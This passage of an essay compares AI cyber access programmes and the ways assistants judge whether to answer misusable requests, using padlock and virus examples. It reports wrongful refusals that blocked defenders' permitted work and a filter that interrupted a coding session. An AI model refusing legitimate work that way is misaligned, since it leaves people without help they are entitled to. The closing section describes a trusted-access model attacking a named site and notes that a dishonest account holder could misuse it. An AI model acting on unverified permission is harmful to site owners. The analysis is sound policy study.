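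Information about wrongful refusals is vaguer. Anthropic warns in its rules that even approved members may have permitted work blocked, but doesn't say how often this happens. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models.

In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes a warning that interrupted his coding session with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. An automated filter had classed his work as cyber activity, and an older, weaker model took over. He applied for access the same day. One person's experience can't show how common such interruptions are, but it suggests that for some honest users they are an afternoon's annoyance rather than the end of a career.

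The most impressive published figures are about benefits. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 had been rated critical or high severity so far. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large, because the data came from a survey of only some partners.

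If defenders repair most of these flaws, the programme will have done a lot of good. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the main difficulty. A long list of unrepaired flaws would also be useful to an attacker who stole it.

None of this measures how well the company chose its members. A badly chosen group could also find 129,000 flaws, and one member could keep a few secret. Anthropic explains when it may remove someone from the Cyber Verification Program, but its rules don't include the number of people removed. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because a company that had removed two members out of a thousand might have chosen its members well or might have missed most of the misuse.

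A company could test its own checks by paying honest researchers from different countries to apply and counting how many it wrongly rejects. It could also ask security experts to apply with false stories and count how many get in. If it published both rates, outsiders could do the calculation from the previous section with real numbers instead of invented ones.

### Judging purpose within a conversation

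Most people never apply to any of these programmes. When they ask an ordinary AI assistant for something that could be misused, whether it helps has to depend on what they have written. For example, a man who has lost the key to the padlock on his garden shed might ask how to open it.

An AI assistant that judges apparent intent will help a man open a padlock if he says it's on his own shed and he lost the key. A thief would get the same help by telling the same story. Meanwhile, the assistant may refuse a father who asks how to open a padlock quietly at night but forgets to mention that his baby is asleep. This method works well on people who announce a bad purpose, but among everyone else it favors those who know how to sound innocent.

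In 2025 OpenAI moved towards judging whether an answer would be safe, based on the harm it could do, instead of guessing what the user intended. If someone asks how to open a lock, suggesting bolt cutters or a locksmith gives a thief almost nothing new, so the assistant can help without knowing who is asking. If the question is about a much better lock, the assistant might explain in general how such locks work and leave out the details of defeating one, without accusing anyone of lying.

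Suppose a man asks an AI assistant how to open a shed with bolt cutters and says the shed belongs to his neighbour, who is away. Advice about bolt cutters is harmless in the abstract, but he has just said he wants to use it for a burglary. A sensible assistant therefore has to give some weight to intent, as well as to the content of its answer. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests.

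Anthropic's 2026 constitution advises its Claude models to consider everyone who might plausibly send the same message. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to get into a locked shed after losing the key, and ten of them are thieves. Claude should answer, because doing so saves 990 people the price of a new door and tells the thieves something they could learn in any hardware shop. If the message mentions that a neighbour is away, Claude should refuse, because a much larger share of the people sending it would be thieves.

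This method makes sense because an AI model gives much the same answer to everyone who asks the same thing, so its answers work like a policy. It also accounts for how severe the harm could be. Even if half of the people asking about padlocks were thieves, the advice would do little damage. But a detailed answer about growing a dangerous virus might be worth withholding even if only one in a million people asking for it were an attacker.

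The three methods lead to different results in the case of the virus that will not grow. An assistant that judges intent would help both the vaccine researcher and the attacker, because neither says anything suspicious. An assistant that judges the answer might offer general advice about healthy cells and contamination, but nothing specific to the dangerous virus. An assistant that considers all the likely senders might do the same, or refuse altogether if even general advice could help an attacker overcome his last obstacle. Under the last two methods, the researcher gets less help than she deserves, even though the assistant may judge that she is very likely honest.

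All three methods can also go wrong because of material the user didn't write. Van de Meer notes that Anthropic's filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. Someone who asks for a summary of a long report could set off the filters because of a paragraph they haven't read.

Access programmes can help people like the researcher by limiting who can ask. If only verified employees of vaccine institutes can send messages, attackers make up a much smaller share of the senders, so a detailed answer is easier to justify. Verification places her in a safer group without assessing her values.

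OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example involving a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit and notes on how to use it. The public version of GPT-5.5 may block the request, or it may offer something safer instead, such as a program that checks whether a website is running a faulty version of React. If the user has trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and sets up a practice server to try it on.

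The user then asks the AI to run the exploit against a named live website. The model with trusted access declines and offers a plan limited to systems the user's organisation owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which fewer people could use, carries out the attack and breaks into the target, which was a test service.

Nothing in the request proves that the user has permission to attack that website. GPT-5.5-Cyber goes ahead because OpenAI has already decided to trust the account. If the dishonest consultant had such an account, he could enter the website of a client who hadn't agreed to a test, and his request would look the same as an honest one. Stopping him would then depend on the monitoring and limits on approved uses that OpenAI says it combines with the model.
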